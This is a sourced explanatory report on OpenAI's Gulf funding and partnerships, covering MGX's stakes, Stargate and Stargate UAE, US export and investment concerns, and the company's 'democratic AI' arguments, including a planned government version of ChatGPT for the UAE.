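# OpenAI and Gulf capital: MGX, Stargate, and how the company defends the partnerships

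## Who are OpenAI's Gulf partners, and what did Altman ask of them in 2024?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, has looked to the Gulf states since 2023 for money, electricity and data-centre sites. Most of its dealings there are with Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). MGX, an investment company backed by the Abu Dhabi state, has a stake in both OpenAI and Stargate, the venture that builds data centres for OpenAI in the United States. OpenAI's first data-centre project abroad is in Abu Dhabi, where its main partner is G42, a local AI company. OpenAI's leaders defend these partnerships as good for the United States. Critics worry that an autocratic government may gain influence over an important technology, and that some of that technology could end up in China.

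Different US authorities handle Gulf investment in OpenAI and exports of American chips to the Gulf. The Treasury-led Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews certain foreign investments in US businesses for national security risk. The Commerce Department grants export licences, which permit companies to send controlled goods or technology, such as advanced AI chips, abroad. OpenAI also sells its services to governments and companies in the Gulf, and its first deal there was a sale of services.

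OpenAI needs outside capital because it spends far more than it earns. In September 2024 it had a little over $3 billion in annual sales and was spending about $7 billion a year, according to *Behind OpenAI's audacious plan to make AI flow like electricity* (2024), a New York Times investigation that appeared in the Oman Observer. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it reportedly took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's "OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen" (November 2026).

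### The fund, the company and the state

Mubadala Investment Company is a sovereign wealth fund that invests on behalf of Abu Dhabi's government. G42 is an AI and cloud-computing company founded in 2018. Mubadala took a stake in G42 in 2020, according to SWFI's *Abu Dhabi Founds AI Investor MGX*. In April 2024, Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board (Microsoft, 2024).

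Abu Dhabi unveiled MGX in March 2024 to invest in AI infrastructure, semiconductors and AI software, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, whose story ran in The Edge Malaysia, that the fund would start with new capital from Abu Dhabi's government and could have more than $100 billion under management within a few years.

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs both MGX and G42. He is a brother of the UAE's president and serves as his national security adviser. In January 2024 he also chaired the $800 billion Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a second state fund called ADQ, and International Holding Company, the country's largest listed firm, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman in talks with Middle East backers over chip venture* (2024), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak,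 is Sheikh Tahnoon's vice chairman at MGX. MGX's board also includes G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and the vice chairman of the UAE's central bank.

Sheikh Tahnoon also makes policy as chair of Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which is responsible for the emirate's policies on AI research, infrastructure and investment. The council announced the creation of MGX, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs inaugural MGX board meeting*. He still holds the main posts. In October 2026 he chaired MGX's third board meeting of the year, according to Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026), and two days later The National's *Sheikh Tahnoon holds talks with US venture capitalist David Fialkow* (2026) gave his title as national security adviser.

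Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs MGX, also runs the state's security policy, writes its AI strategy and chairs the AI company that would be the natural local partner for an American company seeking MGX's money. These posts make it hard to treat MGX as an ordinary financial investor, and they explain why Altman's search for chip money turned so quickly into a question of foreign policy. They do not prove that Sheikh Tahnoon has used one post to serve the ends of another.

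### From a chip start-up to trillions of dollars

Altman was seeking Gulf money before MGX existed. In the weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, he was travelling to the Middle East to raise money for a chip company code-named Tigris. *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East* (Ludlow and Vance, 2023) reported that he had approached Mubadala, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and the Japanese investor SoftBank, among others. He wanted tens of billions of dollars for Tigris and for a separate venture in consumer hardware. At this stage, the plan was for Tigris to develop chips for heavy AI workloads and sell them in competition with Nvidia, which dominates that market, to lower OpenAI's running costs.

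OpenAI's first formal tie to Abu Dhabi was a partnership that G42 announced in October 2023. G42 would build products on OpenAI's models for customers in finance, energy, healthcare and public services. It also agreed to prioritise OpenAI's regional computing needs on its infrastructure in Microsoft's data centres. The announcement contained nothing about an investment in OpenAI or about chip plants.

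By December 2023, Bloomberg's reporters had heard that Altman and G42 were discussing $8 billion to $10 billion for the chip venture. A month later, the plan had changed to a worldwide network of factories to manufacture chips, and Altman, back in his post, was raising money for it, as Ludlow, Bass and colleagues (2024) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips*. Manufacturing chips is far more expensive than designing them. Google, Amazon and Microsoft only design theirs and pay an outside manufacturer to make them. The Financial Times reported in the same week that Altman was discussing the venture with Sheikh Tahnoon in person, and with Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker.

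In February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with investors, including the UAE government, about his chip project, which might require $5 trillion to $7 trillion. An excerpt in OODA Loop's *Sam Altman seeks trillions of dollars to reshape business of chips* (2024) attributes the range to a single unnamed person. Global chip sales were $527 billion in 2023. Fortune (2024) calculated that $7 trillion was 13 times that amount and twice Britain's annual output.

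In March, the week MGX launched, two people told the Financial Times that it was in early discussions about backing the venture. According to an excerpt of that report in OODA Loop, OpenAI had turned to states because it needed more money than ordinary venture capital firms could provide. It was also talking to Temasek, a Singapore state investor.

### What the money was for

Nine people close to the discussions told The New York Times that under Altman's original plan, the UAE would pay for several chip plants, which existing manufacturers would run. Because the UAE would cover the construction cost, TSMC could make chips more cheaply and Nvidia could sell many more of them. OpenAI and other companies would then put the chips into new data centres. Altman had been pitching a rival to Nvidia in 2023, but this plan would increase Nvidia's supply. OpenAI would contribute by committing to buy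 a large share of the output, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeks $5 to $7 trillion*.

Accounts differ on where the factories and data centres would be built. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman aims to build trillion-dollar AI chip infrastructure*, a summary of the Journal's report, says the factories would preferably be in the United States. The New York Times's sources described factories and data centres around the world, including in the Middle East. Altman and his colleagues discussed putting data centres in the UAE because it had more electricity than it needed, while American developers were struggling to get enough.

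Chip plants alone do not explain $7 trillion. Two people briefed on Altman's visit to TSMC's headquarters said that he spoke there of 36 plants and additional data centres, and The New York Times put the cost of a plant at up to $43 billion. That gives

36 × $43 billion = $1,548 billion,

or about $1.5 trillion, a little over a fifth of the total. Tom's Hardware priced a leading-edge plant at only $20 billion to $30 billion, which would bring 36 of them to roughly $0.7 trillion to $1.1 trillion. Either way more than $5 trillion is left over.

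A week after the Journal's story, The Information reported that Altman had privately told people the figure was the total that all participants would need to invest over a period of years, including in land and power for data centres as well as chip manufacturing. That explanation is consistent with OpenAI's proposals later in 2024 for very large data centres at $100 billion each, since the remaining $5.5 trillion would pay for about 55 of them. Some of the people who ridiculed the figure early on had read it differently. Nover's *Sam Altman's wish on a $7 trillion star* quotes Alexis Serfaty of the consultancy Eurasia Group, who reckoned that $7 trillion would buy 300 chip plants, which is right only if all the money goes on plants.

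Altman argued for building so much because he expected demand for computing to grow as its price fell. In *Transcript for Sam Altman*, from March 2024, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that people buy one phone each however many are made, whereas the amount of computing they want depends on its price. He would have an AI read his email all day if computing were cheap, but might save it for trying to cure cancer if it were expensive. He also denied the well-known fundraising figure, saying, "I never said, like, 'We're raising $7 trillion'". When Fridman reminded him that he had joked online about making it $8 trillion, Altman replied that he makes such jokes once misinformation is already circulating.

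In September 2024, OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois told The New York Times, "We are not, nor have we ever been considering multitrillion-dollar projects." She said the world's AI infrastructure might cost trillions over several decades, counting everyone's spending, but that OpenAI itself was exploring something on the scale of hundreds of billions of dollars.

Altman's denial is consistent with the reporting, since he could have described a $7 trillion build-out without proposing to raise the money himself. Bourgeois's denial is harder to reconcile with it. Two people briefed on the TSMC visit said Altman told the company's executives that fulfilling his vision would take $7 trillion. One of them added that the executives found the idea so absurd that they took to calling him a "podcasting bro". This testimony is second-hand and anonymous, so it deserves limited weight. But all nine of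 the newspaper's sources also said that Altman had since reduced his ambition to hundreds of billions, which makes little sense if it had never been larger. Perhaps OpenAI did not count other people's plants and power stations as its own "projects". In that case both accounts are true, but the denial omits most of what Altman was asking others to build.

### Washington's objections

Altman needed the US government's consent as well as the UAE's money, and he seems to have known it early. By February 2024 he had reportedly discussed the plan with Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, and OpenAI said it would keep the government informed. Raimondo's department issues export licences, which American companies already needed to send certain advanced chips to the UAE. In January Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House committee on China, had urged her to consider sanctions on G42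 over its dealings with blacklisted Chinese companies.

Gulf ownership was a second difficulty. The Journal reported that US officials were uneasy about putting the supply of strategic chips under foreign control and about giving Abu Dhabi too much power in the AI market. A Gulf stake in an American chip business could also have triggered a CFIUS review. Nover cited two recent precedents for a refusal: the first Trump administration had stopped Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from buying the American chipmaker Qualcomm, and had blocked the sale of another, Lattice, to a private equity firm with Chinese backing. Hanna Dohmen, an analyst at Georgetown University, told him that the government was eager for new chip plants on American soil but would probably be reluctant to see the UAE involved.

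Both difficulties stemmed from concerns about China. Some White House officials and congressional leaders feared that infrastructure in the UAE would give Beijing indirect access to technology the United States was trying to withhold. The chips would not have to leave Abu Dhabi, because users in China can rent or borrow time on computers elsewhere. Jimmy Goodrich made this argument at length in *Silicon Valley Should Carefully Assess Its AI and Semiconductor Dealings*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He pointed out that Chinese government researchers had recently visited an Abu Dhabi institute to discuss collaboration on AI, and that the institute had bought thousands of Nvidia chips of a type that US rules keep out of China. Sihao Huang of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, cited evidence that some UAE universities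 had worked with Chinese universities linked to the military. Visits and joint research create opportunities for leaks, but neither man presented a case in which controlled chips or computing time had reached the Chinese military through the UAE. Officials still have to assess the risk of a leak because they decide on licences in advance.

Goodrich advised OpenAI and its partners to build in the United States first, and by September 2024 this had become OpenAI's strategy. Altman's associates told The New York Times that it was a way to court the government by helping to build data centres at home and seeking approval for those abroad later. At the White House that month, Altman presented an OpenAI study called "Infrastructure Is Destiny" to Raimondo and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. The study proposed American data centres that would each hold two million AI chips and draw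 five gigawatts of power. Altman told them that such centres could create as many as 500,000 jobs, and warned that China would work with the UAE if the United States did not. OpenAI had also hired Chris Lehane, a lawyer from the Clinton White House, to run its global policy, and two Commerce Department staff who had worked on the CHIPS Act, the law that subsidises American chip plants.

Later in September, President Biden received the UAE's president at the White House, and the two leaders told their officials to draft a memorandum on AI cooperation. *Sam Altman's quest for cheap AI power* (Goldman, 2024) described the meeting as a trade of Gulf money for easier access to American technology. OpenAI was still talking to the Commerce Department, the UAE and the chipmakers about infrastructure abroad, and MGX was among the prospective investors in OpenAI itself.

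## What Gulf money and projects does OpenAI have now?

MGX became a shareholder in OpenAI in October 2024. It has since bought more shares and become a funder of Stargate, while OpenAI has taken on a data-centre project and several service agreements in Abu Dhabi. The dates and totals of most of these deals are public, but the amount MGX paid is almost never disclosed.

### Stargate

On 21 January 2025, SoftBank and OpenAI announced Stargate, a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in US data centres for OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the initial equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, the American software company Oracle and MGX. SoftBank took responsibility for finances and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, became chairman. Oracle was also a technology partner, along with Microsoft, Nvidia and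 the chip designer Arm. MGX was the only funder with no stated role beyond providing money.

OpenAI said that Stargate would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. It is hard to infer MGX's contribution from that figure, because OpenAI did not break it down by funder and a venture can spend borrowed money as well as its owners' cash. Neither OpenAI nor MGX appears to have published how much MGX has paid in since. When OpenAI (2025) described the venture again that May, it named Oracle and SoftBank as its partners but did not mention MGX. That would fit a passive investor, but it doesn't show the size of MGX's stake.

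### Shares in OpenAI

MGX first invested in OpenAI in October 2024, when the company raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. A year later, MGX bought some of the $6.6 billion in shares that current and former employees sold at a valuation of $500 billion. This was a secondary sale, so the money went to the sellers and not to OpenAI.

The largest round came in March 2026, when OpenAI raised $122 billion. MGX co-led it, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) in Gulf News. A lead investor normally negotiates the price with the company, so MGX probably had more say over the terms than most other participants, who included Nvidia and Amazon.

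| Date | Deal | Total | Valuation | Gulf investor | Gulf share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | New shares | $6.6 billion | $157 billion, including the new money | MGX | Undisclosed |
| October 2025 | Secondary sale by staff | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | MGX | Undisclosed |
| March 2026 | New shares | $122 billion | $852 billion, including the new money | MGX, as co-lead | Undisclosed |
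| Since October 2026 | New shares, round still open | About $11 billion secured, target $20 billion | $1.25 trillion, before the new money | MGX and other UAE funds, in talks | Up to $10 billion under discussion in early October |

The table is probably incomplete. It lists three MGX purchases, but Varghese describes the one in March 2026 as MGX's fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI, which would make six including the original. MGX may well have made one of the missing purchases in the $40 billion round that SoftBank led in 2025.

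In March 2026, MGX and the other investors together paid $122 billion for shares in OpenAI, which was then worth $852 billion. That bought them about 14 per cent of the company, so the stake MGX bought must be smaller than that.

#### The round that began in autumn 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. By early October MGX was discussing a syndicate of UAE funds that might contribute up to $10 billion, and the American asset manager BlackRock was also in talks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*. OpenAI did not yet have a lead investor and presented the valuation as fixed.

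Some investors thought the valuation was too high. By 22 October OpenAI had lowered it to $1.25 trillion, and UAE investors were leading the round with Coatue, an American investment firm (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). A week later the fundraising target also fell, to about $20 billion, because some investors had reduced their commitments during a sell-off in AI shares. The Financial Times expected the UAE investors, including MGX, to be the largest backers (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*).

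Only part of the round has closed. Investors wired OpenAI $11 billion on 6 November, and up to $9 billion more could follow in the coming weeks, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Bloomberg's sources for that story did not name the investors, so it is unclear whether any of the $11 billion came from Abu Dhabi. A social media post carried in *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) credited CNBC with a higher figure. But on 1 December the Financial Times, citing six people familiar with the fundraising, still put the amount at about $11 billion. By then OpenAI had given investors more time to commit, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026).

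Investors were frustrated by how little they could see of OpenAI's finances and worried about how fast it was spending cash, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). They raised these complaints during a wider fall in AI shares. OpenAI was also competing for money with its rival Anthropic, which listed on the stock market in November. One investor in both companies called OpenAI the "biggest loser" from that listing.

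As other investors held back, the UAE's possible contribution became more important. Ten billion dollars would have been a third of the original target, and it is half of the reduced one. It would still buy very little of the company. Since the $1.25 trillion valuation leaves out the new money, the UAE funds would receive

$10 billion ÷ ($1,250 billion + $20 billion) ≈ 0.8 per cent

of OpenAI, on top of whatever MGX already owns. If Abu Dhabi has leverage here, it comes from being willing to pay when others are not, and much less from the votes attached to a stake of this size.

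The proposed investment also comes with a data-centre deal. OpenAI would get an option to lease new computing capacity in the region, according to the Financial Times, and CNBC had earlier reported that OpenAI was negotiating for more capacity from the UAE. OpenAI would not have to use the option, but if it did, some of the UAE's investment could return to the UAE as rent.

The Information reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had more than $665 billion of commitments for chips and data centres, as Deutscher notes. Even a full $10 billion from the UAE would pay for only about 1.5 per cent of them, so OpenAI will have to find most of the money elsewhere, for example from customers, lenders or the stock-market listing it plans for 2027.

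### MGX's fund and its stakes in OpenAI's rivals

MGX no longer invests only Abu Dhabi's money. In June 2026 it emerged that the company had raised nearly $50 billion for a single fund from sovereign wealth funds in the region, pension funds around the world and other large institutions. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, described this as the first time the emirate had raised money from outside investors on such a scale. Varghese puts the exact total at $49 billion in commitments, $4 billion above target, and reports that the fund had already invested in 14 companies.

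MGX invests this outside money alongside its Abu Dhabi backers. When MGX buys OpenAI shares, it may therefore be using some foreign pensioners' savings. How much of the money in each OpenAI deal came from the fund and how much was Abu Dhabi's own capital is not public.

Two of OpenAI's main American competitors, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, have also taken MGX's money. MGX already held Anthropic shares when it co-led a $30 billion round that valued the company at $380 billion. It then joined a $65 billion round at a $965 billion valuation and bought more shares in Anthropic's November 2026 listing. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic stake at the close of trading on 19 November. MGX also took part in a $20 billion round for xAI.

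MGX seems to be investing across the AI industry rather than favoring OpenAI. In November it was adding to its Anthropic stake while OpenAI was still trying to fill its own funding round. MGX holds shares in three American laboratories, which makes it less likely that it exists to promote one over the others. Its chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser, and any concern about his access to one laboratory's plans would apply to the other two.

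MGX also invests in the buildings and equipment used for AI. It runs a $30 billion infrastructure investment vehicle with BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia. With other partners, it has bought Aligned Data Centers and committed a further $5 billion to expanding that business. In France, MGX, the state investment bank Bpifrance and the AI company Mistral plan up to three gigawatts of computing capacity, to which Mistral would have priority access. So OpenAI is not the only AI developer for which MGX helps to build data centres.

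### Stargate UAE

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries on 7 May 2025 to build AI infrastructure and services with foreign governments. It offered to help them build data centres in their countries, adapt ChatGPT to their languages and cultures, and set up national start-up funds with local and OpenAI money. Partner countries would in turn invest in the expansion of Stargate. OpenAI aimed for ten projects in a first phase, coordinated with the US government, to promote what it calls democratic AI.

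Abu Dhabi became the first partner about two weeks later. On 15 May, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of a planned AI campus there that would eventually draw five gigawatts. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) that work was starting on a first data centre of one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. G42 would lead a consortium with American companies to build and invest in the infrastructure.

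On 22 May, G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster on the new campus. They expected its first 200 megawatts to start running in 2026. G42 would build the cluster and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, according to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), a page on the UAE president's official site, mohamedbinzayed.ae. Nvidia would supply its GB300 systems, and Cisco would provide the networking and its security. The partners gave SoftBank no specific task. MGX was not one of the six partners, although Sheikh Tahnoon attended the launch.

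The partners did not say who would own the cluster. The operator controls the machines from day to day, but whoever owns the buildings and chips may be able to decide who uses them once an operating contract ends. The lease option under discussion in October 2026 suggests that OpenAI expects to rent any additional capacity in the region, but it does not show who owns Stargate UAE.

#### The pledge to invest in America

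The agreement also provided for UAE investment in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the Abu Dhabi cluster as paired with UAE investment in Stargate's American data centres. The UAE's version is looser, committing "UAE entities" to expand their investments in American digital infrastructure "in projects such as Stargate U.S.", which would leave them free to put the money into another company's data centres.

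Neither OpenAI nor the UAE attached a sum or a date to the pledge, and it is unclear how much of it was new. MGX had been an equity funder of Stargate since January 2025, and the UAE had already promised earlier that year to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Without a figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the UAE has kept the pledge, or whether MGX's existing commitment to Stargate would count towards it.

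#### Construction at the end of 2026

In June 2026 the first phase of the campus was on course to begin operating before the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026), but the war with Iran had disrupted the larger plan. The Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah reported in September that state-backed companies kept working on the site after taking measures to protect workers at the height of the fighting.

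Within a week of that report, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was quietly revising its plans for the five-gigawatt project, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). The original design was a single ten-square-mile site. The UAE now intends to spread the capacity over a network of smaller, hardened sites, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). A decision about the whole campus does not have to delay the first 200 megawatts, which are 4 per cent of the planned total.

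In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that the first 200 megawatts were "expected" to start operating in 2026. By early December, with only weeks left in the year, neither OpenAI nor G42 appeared to have announced that the capacity was running.

### The agreements of November 2026

OpenAI already runs its models on chips inside the UAE. This became public on 2 November 2026, when Altman met Abu Dhabi's crown prince and signed four agreements covering government, investment, business and energy. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a "local inference service", which runs trained models to answer requests. The service uses data centres in the country, but they are not necessarily part of Stargate UAE.

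The service supports the first agreement, with the Abu Dhabi government. The government is converting some of its policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can read, so that OpenAI's models can help officials check permit and certificate applications. A pilot on food imports has begun with the emirate's food safety authority. According to the government's own description of the project, officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision.

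Under the second agreement, Mubadala will work with OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, to use AI to look for investments, analyse them and assess their risks. Inception42 also signed its own five-year agreement to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools across the UAE and to develop AI products with OpenAI for large organisations. This agreement extends the partnership that G42 and OpenAI began in 2023.

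The remaining agreement is with ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) lists energy among the fields where OpenAI is expanding in the emirate. Altman said at the signing that AI would "transform the economics of the energy world".

These agreements make Abu Dhabi's state bodies customers of OpenAI while the emirate's funds are negotiating to buy more of the company. Altman signed them three days after the deadline he had set for investors and four days before the first $11 billion arrived. The timing does not prove that either deal depended on the other. But Mubadala, which co-founded MGX, is now both a client and a shareholder, which gives OpenAI a further commercial reason to keep it satisfied.

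## How do OpenAI's leaders defend these ties?

Altman, Lehane and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, have made most of the company's public case for working with the Gulf. Their main argument is that China will gain whatever money and influence the United States turns away. They also argue that the projects spread democratic AI and that engagement does more good than isolation. They stress that the US government is involved in the plans.

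### The $175 billion

Altman presented an early version of the China argument at a White House roundtable on AI infrastructure on 12 September 2024 (White House, 2024). In *Infrastructure is Destiny* (2024), the study he presented, OpenAI wrote that global infrastructure funds had $175 billion "waiting to be committed." It argued that this money would go either to US-backed projects or to Chinese-backed ones that would entrench autocratic power, with "no third option."

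According to a footnote, OpenAI calculated the $175 billion figure by adding up uncommitted money in infrastructure funds, using two industry reports and data from Preqin, which tracks private investment funds. It counted funds for energy, renewable energy, telecommunications and utilities. It did not list AI or data centres as sectors, so some of the money may have been meant for other projects, such as pipelines or phone masts. OpenAI also did not single out Gulf money or state money.

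OpenAI's description of the money then changed. In its November 2024 infrastructure blueprint, OpenAI (2024) wrote of $175 billion "currently sitting in global funds". In its January 2025 Economic Blueprint, OpenAI (2025) described the same sum as "awaiting investment in AI projects" and warned that it would flow to China-backed projects if the United States did not attract it. The full version, *AI in America* (OpenAI, 2025), has a foreword by Lehane and links to the September study but contains no new calculation.

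Data centres need power stations and fibre-optic cables, so energy and telecoms funds could well pay for part of the AI build-out. But they could also spend the money on infrastructure unrelated to AI, in America or anywhere else. OpenAI's figure therefore shows how much some funds had left to invest, but it is very weak evidence of how much China stood to gain.

Recent investment figures suggest that state investors prefer the United States, so Gulf funds might not choose Chinese projects. The American share of disclosed sovereign investment rose from about 28 per cent in 2021 to over 41 per cent in 2025, according to *Concentration and Convergence* (2026), a review by the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds. Reuters (2026) reported figures from the research firm Global SWF showing that sovereign and public pension funds put $132 billion into the United States in 2025, roughly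 half of their investments that year. China was among the "big losers". Mubadala invested a record $32.7 billion worldwide that year.

OpenAI could reply that the money came because Washington courted it, and that more of it would have gone to China if Washington had been less welcoming. The figures can't rule that out. But Abu Dhabi has kept investing in China while investing in the United States. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, one of the state funds that Sheikh Tahnoon has chaired, made a large investment in MiniMax, a Chinese developer of AI models, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI startup MiniMax Group raises $619m in Hong Kong IPO*. Abu Dhabi is rich enough to invest in both countries, so attracting its money to the United States does not keep it out of China.

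### If America stays away

Altman also warned officials at the White House that China would work with the UAE if the United States did not. Two months later, the infrastructure blueprint proposed that the United States join the UAE and its neighbours in building AI data centres, with safeguards for the technology.

Lehane developed the argument in a March 2025 submission to the White House science office. He wanted the government to think about AI exports as a company thinks about its market (Lehane, 2025). The total market was the whole world except China and its few allies. It included the countries that would prefer to build AI "on democratic rails", and Lehane urged Washington to help as many of them as possible to commit. When OpenAI for Countries began that May, he told Axios that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI (quoted in Maginative's *OpenAI Launches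 Global Initiative to Spread 'Democratic AI' Infrastructure*).

The rails metaphor implies that early choices are hard to reverse. Once a country has filled its data centres with American chips, trained its engineers to use them and built public services on OpenAI's models, switching to Chinese suppliers would be slow and expensive. On this view, the United States should move quickly, even if the first customers are imperfect.

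There is some support for this. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* describes a view among some Washington experts that American chips could win over "swing states" such as the UAE. The newsletter Interconnected found that, to reassure the Americans, some organisations in the UAE had told their engineers not to use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This suggests that access to US technology influences behaviour there.

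But the UAE can use American technology in one part of its economy and Chinese technology in another. Its state-owned telecoms company, e&, works with both Microsoft and the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. The New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that middle powers have gained room to manoeuvre by balancing the United States against China while developing parts of the technology themselves.

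New Lines also notes that the United States leads in advanced chips and data centres, while China is strong in open-weight models. China is weaker in what the UAE most needs from abroad, so Washington has more bargaining power than Altman's warning implies.

#### Engagement with conditions

Scholars who favour conditional engagement start from much the same facts as Altman. American AI developers need electricity and capital, the Gulf has both, and its governments will pursue AI whether or not the United States helps them. They also expect China to fill any gap the United States leaves. But they see the relationship as transactional, and think the UAE might abandon it if it came to believe China was winning.

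They therefore want the United States to attach conditions while its technology is still in demand. Data-centre operators would have to vet their suppliers, restrict access to the buildings, submit to regular outside audits and check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power. These checks would help detect Chinese users and let the United States see how the UAE's own government was using the machines.

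Altman's warning is a reason to make some deal with the UAE, but it doesn't help decide the terms. If American negotiators believed that refusing a deal would hand the UAE to China, they would find it hard to insist on any safeguard it disliked.

OpenAI accepts the need for safeguards. In its security policy for OpenAI for Countries, it promises that nobody will gain access to its models or internal systems without its direct approval, and that it will assess the risks of each new model before deployment. It acknowledges that some models may be too risky for certain locations. Lehane's submission went further and suggested barring "human rights violators" from using data centres for military or intelligence missions. These commitments are sensible, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it was keeping most of them.

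### What "democratic" means

OpenAI's Economic Blueprint bases democratic AI on three values: free and fair competition, freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools within common-sense safety standards, and "preventing government use of AI tools to amass power and control their citizens". It also says governments should not use AI to threaten or coerce other states. Lehane repeated these principles in March 2025, and OpenAI gave a similar list when it launched OpenAI for Countries.

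OpenAI defines democratic AI by how people and governments use the technology and does not require a country to hold elections, so a monarchy could qualify if it respected the limits. Altman has stressed the practical benefits of building in more countries, saying in Fox Business' *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project* that Stargate UAE would help breakthroughs such as safer medicines and personalised learning "emerge from more places".

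The UAE, however, is unlikely to respect those limits. It is a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties, so citizens who thought the government was using AI to amass power could not vote it out. Its authorities already use AI-powered surveillance, facial recognition and tools for monitoring critics and activists, according to The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”*.

Kat Duffy, of the Council on Foreign Relations, told The Preamble that people often confuse serving a government with serving its citizens. Human rights belong to people, she said, so a company supplying AI to a government that denies free expression may be helping it "consolidate control". The law professor Matthew Tokson argues that a ruler who relies on automated systems needs fewer people's cooperation. Soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse orders to attack protesters, and officials sometimes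 leak information, but automated systems do neither.

Tokson is concerned about surveillance and policing systems, and The Preamble offers no evidence that OpenAI's models run any in the UAE. The uses Abu Dhabi announced in November 2026, such as checking permit applications, are much more mundane. So there is no proof that the UAE has broken OpenAI's principle. But neither the launch announcement for OpenAI for Countries nor the security policy explains how the company would check whether a partner government was complying with the principle.

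### A ChatGPT for the UAE government

A more direct test came in February 2026, when OpenAI was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE's government, according to *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026). The chatbot would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

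OpenAI officials confirmed to Albergotti that the government was the intended user. The claim about the political line comes from one anonymous source and describes what the UAE wanted, which may differ from what OpenAI agreed to build. The details were still under discussion. Everyone else in the UAE would keep the global version of ChatGPT, adjusted where Emirati law prohibits certain content.

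On the same day, OpenAI published *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), its own account of local adaptation. It sets limits for every deployment, including those under OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI says it will not allow its models to be used for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic life. For consumer products such as ChatGPT, it says localisation may change the language or tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires an omission, ChatGPT will tell the user what type of information is missing and why. It will also identify any information added.

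Under this policy, a user in Abu Dhabi who asked about a banned subject would at least learn that the law had blocked part of the answer. That is better than secret censorship because the user knows to look elsewhere, but OpenAI would still be censoring answers for the state.

It is also unclear which of OpenAI's promises cover the government's version. Its commitments to presenting balanced facts and making omissions visible apply to products it provides directly to consumers, and a tool built with G42 for officials may not count as one. A chatbot that slanted its facts towards the monarchy would break those commitments if they applied. Otherwise, OpenAI's general limits on persecution, surveillance and manipulation would still apply, but they leave more room for a political slant.

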